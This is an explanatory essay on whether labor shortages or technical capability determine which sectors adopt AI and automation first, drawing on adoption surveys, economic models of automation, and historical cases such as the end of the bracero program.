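# Labor scarcity or technical capability: what decides which sectors adopt AI first

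## The question and how each side of it is measured

Labor scarcity and technical capability are the two main explanations for the order in which sectors adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and automation. Trucking companies and nursing homes complain that they cannot find enough workers. Yet 72.9% of British transport and storage firms use no AI (Mitchell 2026, *Transport & storage firms boost AI use by 11 points*), and American health care trails finance and professional services in adopting it (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Software developers, by contrast, took up AI faster than almost any other occupation while companies were slowing their hiring.

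Under the scarcity explanation, automation comes first to sectors where workers are hard to find, leave quickly or cost more each year, because employers who cannot fill jobs gain the most from a machine that does part of the work. Under the capability explanation, it comes first where the technology already works, regardless of hiring conditions. In the early 2020s, that meant text and computer code. A third possibility is that a sector adopts AI only when it has both a labor shortage, which gives employers a reason to buy, and a system capable of doing the work. Software does not fit this last view well, because capable systems were available but, by most signs, there was no labor shortage.

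Labor scarcity can even hinder adoption. *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026), a study of German firms, points out that companies need digital and analytical skills to use AI. A company short of people with those skills may want AI but be unable to adopt it.

### Shortages, turnover and high pay

Labor scarcity means too few suitable workers at the pay and conditions on offer. An employer who gets no applicants for night shifts at $14 an hour may have learned only that $14 is too little for night shifts. Researchers don't observe scarcity directly, so they look for signs of it in unfilled jobs, high turnover and rising wages. These signs often appear separately.

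The job openings rate is unfilled jobs as a share of all jobs, filled and unfilled. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* counts a job as open only if the position exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. A nursing home with 95 staff and 5 such openings has a rate of 5%. The Bureau collects these figures by industry, not occupation, so it counts a hospital's openings for nurses and cooks together.

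Turnover is the number of workers who leave in a year as a share of the average workforce. A trucking company that employs 100 drivers on average and loses 90 in a year has a turnover of 90%. If it replaces each one within a week, fewer than two jobs are open on average, and its openings rate is below 2%. The company has trouble keeping drivers and spends a lot on recruiting and training, but it isn't short of drivers.

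Wage pressure is pay rising faster than usual because employers compete for workers, so a job can pay well without it. Software developers at a company with a hiring freeze may earn several times what a care aide earns without any wage pressure, while the aide's employer may have to raise a low wage twice in a year. High pay gives employers a reason to automate even when replacements are easy to hire. Some AI adoption in software that seems due to technical capability could therefore be due to high pay.

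Employers' complaints are weaker evidence than any of these measures. In a September 2026 survey, carriers ranked driver shortage and turnover above economic concerns (Guthrie, *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey*, 2026). Three weeks later, fuel prices topped a different industry list (FleetOwner, *Trucking industry's greatest concern*, 2026). The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, had for years put the shortfall at about 80,000 drivers, but in late 2025 it retreated to the claim that too few drivers are qualified (Overdrive, *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative*, 2025).

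### Why a shortage can last

Persistent shortages puzzle economists because employers who want more workers than they can get should raise pay. Higher pay draws some people into the work and persuades some employers to make do with fewer, until the gap closes. The Cato Institute's *There Is No Labor Shortage* argues that a true shortage can exist only where the law caps pay, and that anywhere else labor just costs more than employers would like. Yet American hospitals have been short of nurses since the Second World War, according to Christina DePasquale, who studies hospital mergers and nurses' pay, even though pay has had about eighty years to adjust.

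Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs for older people and for people on low incomes, limit what they pay for care. Wages make up most of the cost of home care, so a fixed price for a visit effectively caps the aide's pay, even though no law does so directly. The strict definition of a shortage requires such a cap, and here it is indirect. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* links the "critical" staffing shortages in nursing homes to years of low wages, overwork and a lack of public investment in the workforce.

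Licensing also limits how quickly the supply of nurses can grow, because nurses need years of training and nursing schools need instructors before they can admit more students. In the short run, a hospital that raises pay can at best attract nurses from other hospitals. If demand for care grows every year as the population ages, the shortage may be just as large when new nurses graduate. Some home care aides can start after a week of formal training, so the price of care more likely explains their shortage.

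The remaining reason is that a firm may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one recruit. Econlib (2016) gives the example of a firm with 100 programmers, all earning $20 an hour, that wants one more and can find nobody below $21. If the firm pays all its programmers the same, the new one costs $21 plus a $1 raise for each of the other 100, or $121 an hour. If the extra programmer would bring in $60 an hour, the firm would hire at $21 but not at $121, so it advertises the job at $20 and leaves it open. The manager experiences a shortage, and the vacancy may be counted as one in the statistics, although the firm could fill it by paying more.

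Economists describe such a firm by the elasticity of labor supply that it faces, written ε: the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. In the example a 5% raise brings 1% more workers, so ε is 0.2. With w for the wage, one more worker costs roughly

w × (1 + 1/ε)

which here is 20 × (1 + 5), or $120. The example exaggerates for clarity. With ε at 4 the extra worker would cost $25, and where many employers compete for workers who move easily, ε is so large that the cost is close to the wage itself.

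Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) trace employers' power over wages to three sources. Workers need time to find another job, they care about different features of a job, such as the commute, and so will not leave over a small difference in pay, and there may be few employers in their line of work. DePasquale emphasizes the last source for nurses, because a wave of hospital mergers over 30 years has left them fewer employers to choose from.

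A licensing bottleneck should produce both vacancies and rising pay. Fixed prices for care, or an employer's power over wages, can produce vacancies while pay barely moves, so a researcher who accepts only rising wages as proof of scarcity will miss the shortages at many nursing homes. Carioli and colleagues avoid this problem by counting vacancies that a firm could not fill, filled late, or filled with someone who lacked the required qualifications. About 37% of the German firms they studied had at least one such vacancy in 2017.

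### Capability, exposure, adoption and deployment

Capability, also called technical readiness, is how reliably a system does a task under working conditions. A task can be ready for automation in one setting and not in another. For example, automatic emergency braking, which slows a vehicle when it detects a likely collision, works well in some vehicles and poorly in others. In June 2026 the head of the American Trucking Associations told a US Senate subcommittee that the technology was mature in heavy trucks after more than a decade on the market, but still under development for medium-duty trucks and specialized work vehicles, which need different brakes and sensor placements (Spear 2026, *Statement of Chris Spear*). Spear was arguing against a federal mandate for medium-duty and specialized vehicles and so had an interest in the distinction, but it is still real.

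Exposure is an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. If a nurse's job has ten tasks and AI could help with three of them (writing notes, summarizing a record and drafting discharge instructions), the job's exposure is 30%.

Adoption means that a firm or worker reports any use of the technology. A trucking company has adopted AI if its office staff ask a chatbot to word an email to a customer. Deployment means that the system does real work in normal operation, beyond a trial. A driverless truck counts as deployed if it carries customers' freight every week with nobody in the cab, but not if it only runs on a test track.

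Economists also separate labor-saving technology, which lowers the value of one more worker to the employer, from labor-complementary technology, which raises it. The driverless truck is labor-saving. A route planner that lets each driver make more deliveries raises the value of one more driver if customers want more deliveries, but lowers it if the amount of freight is fixed. Survey answers can obscure this distinction. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 66% of US firms that use AI use it only to help workers with tasks they already do, but these firms may still end up wanting fewer workers.

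Most figures for "AI use" measure adoption, and they disagree widely even about that. Allen compared three US surveys from the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
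| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

Much of the gap between counts of workers and counts of firms comes from firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up under 1% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms use AI most, so counting workers gives a far higher figure than counting firms. Surveys of managers also miss workers who use AI without their employer's knowledge.

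The wording of the survey question matters as much. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the bureau at first asked about AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 it widened the question to any business function. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, found that 10% of firms reported using AI in September, before the change, and 17.3% in November, after it. Few of those firms can have changed much in two months, so the new wording probably explains most of the increase.

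Under the wider question, a company that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs driverless trucks. The first case is much more common. Bonney and colleagues found that writing and editing lead the uses of generative AI at work, at 85%, and that distribution and production are among the business functions least likely to involve AI. So a trucking company that reports using AI is most likely using it in the office.

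### What "predicts better" can mean

Whether scarcity or capability better predicts adoption depends on what is being predicted. One option is to rank sectors by AI use and test whether ranking them by labor scarcity or by technical capability comes closer. This test favors capability, which differs enormously between tasks such as writing code and bathing a frail patient. There are also only about twenty broad sectors, so a few can determine the result, and survey wording can change where they rank. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, the reported rate of AI use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, by Allen's calculation.

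Labor scarcity has the advantage over technical capability when the forecast ranks firms within a sector. Two trucking companies can buy the same systems from the same suppliers, so capability hardly varies between them, and size, money, management and trouble with hiring are left to explain who buys first. Carioli and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They compared the vacancies each firm struggled to fill in 2017 with its later use of AI, leaving out firms that had adopted AI earlier and controlling for sector. Because the test compares firms within a sector, it cannot explain why banks use more AI than trucking companies.

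A forecast can also try to predict when a sector will first use AI, and a chronic shortage is little help with that. If hospitals have lacked nurses since the 1940s, the shortage alone cannot explain why a tool arrives in 2025 and not in 1985. A sudden shortage or a new capability could. First use also differs from spread. Goldschlag notes that the first industrial robot, Unimate, entered use in 1961, and that sixty years later only 12% of US manufacturing plants used robots.

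The three tests could give different answers without contradicting each other. Sectors that handle text might rank first, the firms with the worst staff shortages might adopt first within each sector, and adoption might start after the release of the first system that worked.

### Safety-relevant roles

The choice between the explanations matters most in safety-relevant roles, meaning work in which an error can injure or kill someone, or remove a protection that others rely on. Examples include driving a truck, measuring out a drug dose and lifting a nursing home resident out of bed. Maintaining a hospital's login system also counts because an error could remove a protection, while building a shopping page usually doesn't.

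If capability decides adoption, AI should reach these roles once it does the work reliably. If scarcity decides, it may arrive sooner, because the employer compares an imperfect system with an empty post rather than a good worker. Adopting such a system is not always reckless, since people also get hurt when a night shift is unstaffed.

Several kinds of evidence can help decide between labor scarcity and technical capability, and each suits a different version of the question. Economic models show when scarce labor should speed up automation. Past labor shortages, and the machines that followed them, are evidence mainly about timing, while statistical studies of firms help show who adopts first within a sector. Comparisons of exposure scores with actual use test the ranking of sectors. Trucking, elder care, nursing and software differ in their mix of scarcity and capability, and work in the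 first three is largely safety-relevant.

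## When scarce labor speeds up automation, according to economic theory

The idea that expensive labor leads people to build machines is much older than AI. The British economist John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labor, capital and other inputs is "a spur to invention", and that the resulting inventions use less of whatever has become expensive. Thirty years later the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk used the same idea to explain why American factories of the nineteenth century took up labor-saving machinery faster than British ones. Land was plentiful in the United States, so farm work paid well and factory owners had to match those wages. Habakkuk wrote of the "dearness and inelasticity" of American labor. Inelasticity here means that higher pay attracted few extra workers, which corresponds to a low ε.

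The Habakkuk hypothesis is the idea that scarce labor encourages innovation. Daron Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) showed that scarce labor discourages innovation in most of the models economists use to study growth.

### High wages and the spinning jenny

In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2007) quantified the argument that high wages encouraged mechanization. He studied the spinning jenny, a hand-powered frame that the Lancashire weaver James Hargreaves built in the 1760s to let one person spin many threads at once. The French knew about the jenny. In 1771 John Holker, an English exile who inspected factories for the French government, sent his son to Lancashire to get one, and workers in Normandy copied it. Still, France had only about 900 jennies in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support, while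 Britain reportedly had 20,070 in 1788.

Allen explains the gap by comparing the cost of a spinner's time with the price of the machine. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings in England and 140 livres in France, and lasted about ten years. In his central case, a woman spins part-time, for the equivalent of 100 full days a year. The jenny triples what she makes in an hour, so she can make the same amount of yarn in about 67 fewer days. At the English rate of 6¼ pence a day, she saves 35 shillings a year, or 28 after maintenance, and the jenny pays for itself in two and a half years. At the French rate of 9 sous a day, she saves 30 livres a year, or 16 after maintenance, and the jenny takes almost nine years to pay for itself. The annual return is 38% in England and 2.5% in France, when other investments returned about 15%. For India, where Allen had to estimate the price of a jenny,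 the return is −5.2%.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) object that Allen assumes a woman who bought a jenny would spin no more yarn than before. By Allen's figures, a French spinner who kept working 100 days a year and sold three times as much yarn at the same rate would gain about 90 livres a year and recover the price of the jenny in under two years. The rate would have fallen if many spinners had done this, but low French wages probably explain less of France's reluctance to adopt the jenny than Allen's returns suggest.

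Both wages and interest rates were higher in the United States than in Britain, so American manufacturers had more reason to replace workers with machines but paid more to finance them. The economist Peter Temin concluded in 1966 that they must have been shorter of capital than of labor. James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, separated industries to reconcile this with the view that scarce labor encouraged mechanization. American factories were ahead in mechanization only in a few industries, such as guns, clocks, nails and furniture, which relied on skilled workers and produced 7% of manufacturing output in 1849. In those industries, machines could replace skilled labor and worked well with America's abundant raw materials, so they paid for themselves even at high interest rates. In the rest of manufacturing, high wages weren't enough to make machines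 worth buying at those rates.

### When scarcity discourages new technology

A shortage of workers also leaves fewer people to use a new technology, and higher labor costs reduce a firm's profits. Route-planning software that earns an extra $20 a day per driver is worth $2,000 a day to a company with 100 drivers, but $1,600 after 20 of them leave. A driverless truck, by contrast, is worth most on the routes that have lost their drivers.

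Acemoglu turned this difference into a general condition. Write output as Y(L, Z, θ), where L is labor, Z stands for other inputs such as land and capital, and θ is the level of technology. Better technology costs more, so its supplier improves it until the last improvement earns only what it costs. Whether scarcity speeds up technology therefore depends on whether losing workers raises or lowers the value of that last improvement, which is given by the sign of

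∂²Y / ∂L ∂θ

This expression measures how much an improvement in technology changes the value of one more worker. Because the order of differentiation does not matter, it also measures how much one more worker changes the value of the improvement. If the expression is negative, the technology is labor-saving and becomes more valuable when a worker is lost, so scarcity encourages it. If it is positive, the technology is labor-complementary, and scarcity discourages it.

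In many textbook models, a labor shortage slows technology down. This is always true in the Cobb-Douglas form, the one economists use most, because technology there multiplies what each worker produces. A shortage tends to speed technology up when machines take over workers' tasks. In Acemoglu's model, it always does so if workers and machines share another input in fixed supply, such as land. Without that input, it does so only if labor's share of income is small or improving the technology is cheap.

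One of his numerical examples shows how strong the effect can be. In it, a minimum wage has the same effect as a labor shortage, and θ measures how far production has shifted from workers to machines. When the minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5, employers cut employment by about half and θ rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Total output can rise or fall, because the technology is better but far fewer people work.

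A general labor shortage raises wages in every sector, so it speeds up technological progress in sectors where technology is labor-saving and slows it in the others. When researchers compare the two groups, part of the gap they find may therefore come from the sectors that slowed down. Acemoglu thought that the major machines of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may well have been labor-saving, but that technology in rich countries may no longer be. He left this as an open empirical question whose answer probably varies by period and industry.

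### The adoption rule

The models that suit automation best treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can do. Joseph Zeira built an early one in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), where new machines need less labor but more capital, and only countries with high productivity adopt them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, state the rule that firms in such a model follow. Among the tasks that a machine can do, firms switch to the machine when

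W / A > P

where W is the wage, A is how much a worker produces relative to the machine, and P is the price of using the machine. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and does twice as much in an hour as a machine. A machine's hour of output then costs $15 if a worker does it. A machine that rents for $20 an hour stays in the showroom until the wage passes $40.

Capability determines which tasks firms can automate. If no machine can lift a frail person out of bed, firms can't automate that task, however high the wage goes. A better machine also shrinks A, the worker's advantage. When a type of worker becomes scarcer, the wage W rises, and machines that were slightly too expensive become worth buying. Adoption here means deploying the machine.

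In *Automation*, a review of this literature, Restrepo (2023) notes that the cost savings from automation are large when the machine is productive and the skills it replaces are scarce. Otherwise the savings are small. Economists call such technologies "so-so", and they can displace many workers while doing little to lower costs.

Over longer periods, labor scarcity can also change technical capability. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, developers put more effort into automation when the workers it replaces earn higher wages. This response is strongest in industries that depend most on those workers and in industries whose tasks are easiest to automate. Robert Allen similarly argues that nobody had reason to invent the spinning jenny in countries where nobody would have used it. He adds that high wages were not enough without a market. The Dutch Republic paid high wages but had no cotton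 industry, and it produced no jenny.

The cost of using AI includes the cost of getting the work right. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count the computing needed for an acceptable result, including retries, and the time people spend reviewing and correcting it. Because reviewers also earn wages, a rise in wages makes AI more expensive to use. If a system needs 30 minutes of checking for every hour of work it replaces, a $2 rise in the hourly wage adds $1 to the cost of using it, so the net saving grows by only $1 per hour replaced. A labor shortage therefore does the least to encourage adoption of the systems that need the most supervision.

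The simple rule also misses shortages that don't raise pay. Restrepo's version assumes that no employer has power over wages, yet such power is one of the main reasons a vacancy can stay open. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built a model in which a firm with an open job can automate it for a one-time cost that varies from firm to firm. The firm automates if that cost is less than the value of an automated job minus the value of keeping the vacancy open. Automating becomes more attractive in a boom, when firms compete for workers, and the threat of it weakens workers' position in pay negotiations. Scarcity could thus lead firms to automate while wages barely move.

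### A worked example

Suppose an employer pays a worker $30 an hour. A machine can produce the same output for $22 an hour, but it fails in 5% of hours, and each failure costs the employer $200. Failures add an average of 0.05 × $200 = $10 an hour, which brings the machine's cost to $32. The worker is $2 an hour cheaper, so the employer doesn't buy the machine.

Now suppose that 15% of the hours go unfilled. An unfilled hour costs nothing in wages but loses $50 of output, so the average hour costs

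0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 50 = $33

The vacancies cost this employer as much as raising pay from $30 to $33 would if the raise filled every hour. The employer therefore now buys the machine, which still costs $32 and is no more reliable than before. The vacancies have the same effect as a higher W, even if pay never changes.

With a failure rate of 20%, the machine costs 22 + 0.20 × 200 = $62 an hour. Leaving a post permanently empty costs only $50 an hour, so no labor shortage could make the machine worth using.

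Turnover raises labor costs even when there are no vacancies. An employer with 90% turnover who spends $8,000 on recruiting and training each new worker pays $7,200 a year for each post, or $3.60 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. This brings the cost of a worker to $33.60 an hour, so the employer buys the machine with the 5% failure rate even though every hour is filled.

| Employer's situation | Cost of an hour without the machine | Failure rate at which the machine costs the same |
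|---|---|---|
| Every hour filled, no turnover | $30.00 | 4.0% |
| 15% of hours unfilled | $33.00 | 5.5% |
| Every hour filled, 90% turnover | $33.60 | 5.8% |
| 15% of hours unfilled and 90% turnover | $36.06 | 7.0% |
| Nobody ever fills the post | $50.00 | 14.0% |

If the machine's failure rate is below 4%, the employer would buy it even without a labor shortage. If the rate is above 14%, leaving the post empty is cheaper. Labor scarcity affects the decision only between those rates, and the realistic shortages in the table change the highest failure rate the employer would accept by at most three percentage points.

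The upper limit depends on what an empty hour costs. If an unstaffed hour on a hospital ward costs $100 because patients come to harm, even the machine that fails 20% of the time becomes worth buying once about 46% of hours go unfilled. If a public insurer pays only $36 for the hour, an empty hour loses the employer $36, and with 15% of hours unfilled the average cost is $30.90 per hour. The employer has the same shortage as before but keeps its workers and its vacancies, because the missing hours would have earned too little to justify buying a machine. Many home care agencies could be in this position.

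The employer in the example switches all at once when AI becomes cheaper than workers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives the more general result that, if nothing else constrains the choice, the cheapest arrangement jumps from people to AI instead of shifting gradually. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) allows for a less accurate system to do part of a task and people to finish it. This can cost less than using only people or only AI, because the last improvements in accuracy are often the most expensive. An employer who is short of staff may therefore start with a system that can do only part of the job.

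### What the rule leaves out

The example ignores the cost of installing the machine and retraining staff. With 15% of hours unfilled, the machine saves $1 an hour, or $2,000 a year for each post. If installation and retraining cost $100,000, an employer with 10 such posts needs five years to recover the money, before interest, and an employer with 100 posts needs six months. Esposito and Zhang leave such fixed costs out of their main model and note that the savings would have to cover them. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, most of the fixed cost is an engineering team that develops and maintains the system, and it can make adoption unprofitable even when each task would be cheaper. Employers with the worst shortages can also have trouble financing a machine. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny cost half a year's earnings in Britain but a year and a half of earnings in France,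 so the spinners with the lowest pay also had the most trouble buying one.

Machines also need people to run them. In an extended version of Leduc and Liu's model, automation replaces low-skill workers but requires high-skill ones, whose wages rise in a boom, making automation more expensive. The effect of a shortage then depends on which workers are scarce. A trucking company that can't find drivers has a reason to buy driverless trucks, but if it can't find technicians either, it may be unable to keep those trucks on the road.

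Regulation can prevent a task from being automated. If the law requires a licensed nurse to give an injection, the employer can't use a machine instead, however well it works and whatever nurses cost. Regulation can also encourage automation. Acemoglu cites his work with Amy Finkelstein on a Medicare payment reform that raised labor costs for hospitals with many Medicare patients. Those hospitals appear to have responded by adopting more technology.

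The $200 cost of a failure in the example represents several costs that are hard to estimate. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) includes legal liability, regulatory penalties and damage to the firm's reputation. It also allows for a system that becomes less reliable over time, so that the risk of error is higher at the same reported confidence. An employer who bought a machine that failed 5% of the time could be running it at an 8% failure rate a year later without knowing.

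The employer also counts only the costs it pays. If each failure costs $300 but $100 of that falls on a patient or another driver, the employer still buys the machine, even though its full cost of $37 an hour is more than the $33 for the understaffed workforce.

### Predictions that evidence can test

If the theory is right, a labor shortage should lead to automation only where a machine can already do the task or developers can soon make one that does. Where no machine can do the task, a long shortage should lead to vacancies, higher pay or less output. When a capable machine arrives, the employers with the most unfilled hours and the highest turnover should buy it first. If labor becomes scarcer after that, adoption should rise sharply, which the capability explanation doesn't predict.

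Scarcity should have the largest effect where the machine costs nearly as much as the worker. Employers can be expected to adopt a system that is far cheaper than the worker whether or not they have trouble hiring. This could explain why software companies adopted AI while they were cutting back on hiring, since a tool that saves a developer even an hour a month can pay for itself. The software case is evidence against a theory in which only shortages matter, but it is consistent with the adoption rule, because W can be high without a shortage.

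Labor scarcity and technical capability should also reinforce each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo predict this in their model and report the pattern for industrial robots in aging countries. A study that treats scarcity and capability as separate causes, each with a constant effect, would not capture this interaction.

Wages are a poor measure of scarcity in such tests, because automation changes them. In the growth model of Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2006), high wages encourage firms to use machines, which then raise wages further, whereas in Leduc and Liu's model the mere possibility of automation holds wages down. A researcher who finds high wages and many machines in the same industry can't tell which came first. A better test uses a labor shortage that began for reasons unrelated to technology. *Fighting for Growth*, a study of industrializing England, uses the navy's recruitment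 of men from coastal areas that warships could easily reach. Where the navy took more men, employers adopted more labor-saving machines, while the link with other kinds of technology was weak, as Acemoglu's condition implies.

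## Past labor shortages and the machines that followed

The navy's recruitment of men along the English coast is a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. A new immigration law, a flood, or a government's decision about where to house migrants can change the supply of workers in the same way.

Researchers then use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares places that lost many workers with places that lost few, before and after the event. If the share of farms with a harvester rises by 30 percentage points in the first group and by 10 in the second, the estimated effect of losing workers is 20 points. This assumes that the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the event.

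### The end of the bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican laborers, known as braceros, for six weeks to six months at a time. At its height the program supplied almost half a million workers a year. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage farmers had to offer braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. Both administrations wanted to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

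In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) tested whether ending the bracero program for Mexican guest workers helped domestic farm workers. They searched government and presidential archives for the number of braceros in each state, and measured each state's exposure by the Mexican share of its hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. That share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas. Another 17 states had some braceros, and 23 had none.

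The test would be invalid if machines had caused the program to end, for example if growers had stopped defending it because they no longer needed the workers. Votes in Congress suggest this did not happen, since support fell sharply in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros.

In a typical high-exposure state, braceros made up about 30% of seasonal labor. Clemens and colleagues calculated that losing them would raise farm wages by about 12% if farmers changed nothing, and by about 3% if farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used. They rejected both predictions, because wages in high-exposure states rose no faster than elsewhere. Employment of American seasonal workers did not grow either. Unauthorized migrants don't seem to have filled the gap in the first years, since over 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning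 to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much right afterward.

They attribute this to farmers switching to another way of growing the crop. Suppose a valley has 100 equal farms. A farm that picks by hand needs ten workers, and a farm with a harvester needs five. With 900 workers, 80 farms pick by hand and 20 use the machine. If 300 workers leave, 20 farms pick by hand and 80 use the machine, and the remaining 600 workers all have jobs. Each kind of farm runs exactly as it did before, so one more worker is worth as much as before and the wage stays the same. The wage starts to rise only when fewer than 500 workers are left, because by then every farm already has a harvester.

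In this case a shortage leads to a lot of automation that a researcher watching wages would miss. This happens only when the machine already costs about as much as the workers it replaces, so some farms use it and others don't.

### Crops with a harvester and crops without one

Tomato harvesting machines had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could harvest, but for several years few growers bought one. California used more bracero labor than any other state, and tomatoes used more than any other crop. When the braceros left, California's tomato growers adopted the harvester almost immediately. Ohio's tomato growers, who had used practically no braceros, made no such switch. Yearly records of tomato mechanization exist only for these two states, so some other difference between them could have contributed.

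The comparison between crops is more informative, because crops lost workers under the same law whether or not a machine could harvest them. Clemens and colleagues tracked production of nine crops, comparing states that had used many braceros with states that had used few. The table combines their results with the foreign share of each crop's seasonal work, which San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, took from government reports. Nearly all foreign seasonal farm workers were Mexican.

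| Crops | Suitable machine in 1964 | Foreign share of seasonal work, 1964 | Production in bracero states after 1964, relative to other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Yes, but not for the fresh market | 26% | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | Yes | 4% | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | For part of the work | 20% | Larger, longer fall |
| Asparagus, celery, citrus, cucumbers, lettuce, strawberries | No | 14% to 55% | Large, lasting fall in five of the six |

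Cotton is a weak test because its growers had few foreign workers left to lose by 1964. Tomatoes are a better one because the foreign share of their workers was near the middle of the range for the six crops without a machine. Tomato growers replaced the braceros with harvesters and soon recovered. Most growers of crops without a machine produced less. They could have raised wages to attract other workers, but only until planting something else or leaving the land idle became more profitable.

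Few tomato growers mechanized before 1964, when they had a working machine but also plenty of labor. Lettuce growers faced a severe labor shortage after 1964 but could not mechanize because they had no machine. Growers switched rapidly where they had both a shortage and a working machine, as the adoption rule predicts. The tomato machine remained unsuited to delicate fresh-market tomatoes despite the shortage.

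### Inventions after the braceros left

Developers can also respond to a shortage by building machines that don't yet exist. San tested this with about 2,500 US patents for harvesting and mowing technology from 1948 to 1985, assigning each patent to the first crop that its text mentions. The study covers 16 crops, whose foreign share of seasonal work ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce, and estimates

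ln E(patents) = β × foreign share × after 1964 + crop effect + year effect

The crop effect controls for lasting differences between crops, and the year effect controls for changes common to all of them. β is about 3.3, so a crop with one percentage point more foreign labor gained about 3.3% more patents after the program ended. A crop with 16 points more foreign labor, a typical difference between crops, gained about 71% more patents, or almost three extra a year for a crop that had averaged four.

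The increase began right after the program ended, peaked within three or four years, and lasted at least 15 years. Inventors probably had some designs nearly ready in 1964, but those designs can't explain an effect that persisted into the 1980s.

The increase was also concentrated in the work that used the most labor. Patents for harvesting, which took about half of the hours needed to grow a crop, rose by about 3.1% for each point of foreign labor. Patents for cultivating plants, which took about a quarter, rose by 0.9%, and patents for working the soil, which took about 15%, did not rise. This fits Acemoglu's condition that scarce labor encourages technology that replaces workers.

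Braceros might have gone to crops that were about to see many new inventions anyway. To check, San predicted each crop's foreign share from its distance from the Mexican border and the Mexican share of the local population in 1940, neither of which later inventions could have influenced. The estimated effect was between 3.0% and 4.8% per point, close to the original result.

Individual crops vary much more than the average suggests. Lettuce, the crop most dependent on braceros, had 9 harvesting patents in the 17 years before 1965 and only 16 in the 21 years after. Grapes, where 3% of workers were foreign, went from 13 patents to 124 over the same periods, so something other than the bracero program must have driven invention there. Patents also did not always lead to working harvesters, and in most of the crops without a machine, production stayed down in the years when patents were increasing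 fastest.

After the bracero program ended, farm values fell permanently in the counties that had depended most on braceros, compared with other counties in the same group of states. Mechanization limited the loss, but growers' opposition to ending the program suggests they would have preferred to keep the workers. Immigrant labor later became plentiful again, and according to *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, in the magazine Choices, US farms then had little incentive to invest in labor-saving machines until fairly recently. In 1979 opponents of the tomato harvester sued the University of California for using public money to develop it.

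The evidence about growers who bought an existing machine should apply to AI better than the evidence about patents. Like the tomato harvester, a driverless truck is expensive, does one job and may sit unsold while drivers are easy to find. A general AI model is different because its developer sells it to banks, software companies and hospitals at the same time, so a shortage of nurses has little influence on whether the next model gets built. The shortage can still influence the last step, in which a supplier turns the model into a product that hospitals can use.

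San also reasons that if plentiful labor discourages labor-saving inventions, AI that displaces workers will make labor more plentiful and so reduce the incentive to develop more such AI. This effect would be strongest for a technology that one industry buys to replace one kind of worker. It should be weaker for general models, because their developers can still sell to understaffed employers in other industries.

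### A flood, immigrant cities and resettled Germans

The Great Mississippi Flood of 1927 drove many Black farm workers out of the flooded counties of the American South, and they did not return. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared these counties with similar ones nearby that had stayed dry. Over time, landowners in the flooded counties modernized their farms and came to use more capital than those in the dry counties. The landowners in the flooded counties had tried to keep Black workers from leaving, which suggests that, like the growers in California, they mechanized because they had lost cheap labor and not because they preferred machines.

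A flood also destroys buildings, equipment and livestock, and farmers who have to replace them may choose something more modern whether or not they are short of workers. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of labor scarcity in the flood than in the bracero program, but the flood does show that the effect isn't limited to immigration law.

American factories followed a similar pattern. The economist Ethan Lewis compared metropolitan areas by the number of low-skilled immigrants who arrived between 1980 and 1990. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo's summary of his 2011 study, plants that made equipment and fabricated metal adopted more automation where fewer of these immigrants arrived. But immigrants choose where to live. If they avoided places where factories were automating and jobs were disappearing, the same pattern would appear even if the labor shortage had not caused the automation.

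About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to West Germany after the Soviet Union collapsed, and many were willing to take low-skilled manual jobs. In 1996 and 1997, most West German states began assigning the newcomers to regions to spread them more evenly (Danzer et al., 2024). This removed much of their choice about where to live, so a region could gain workers without having attracted them.

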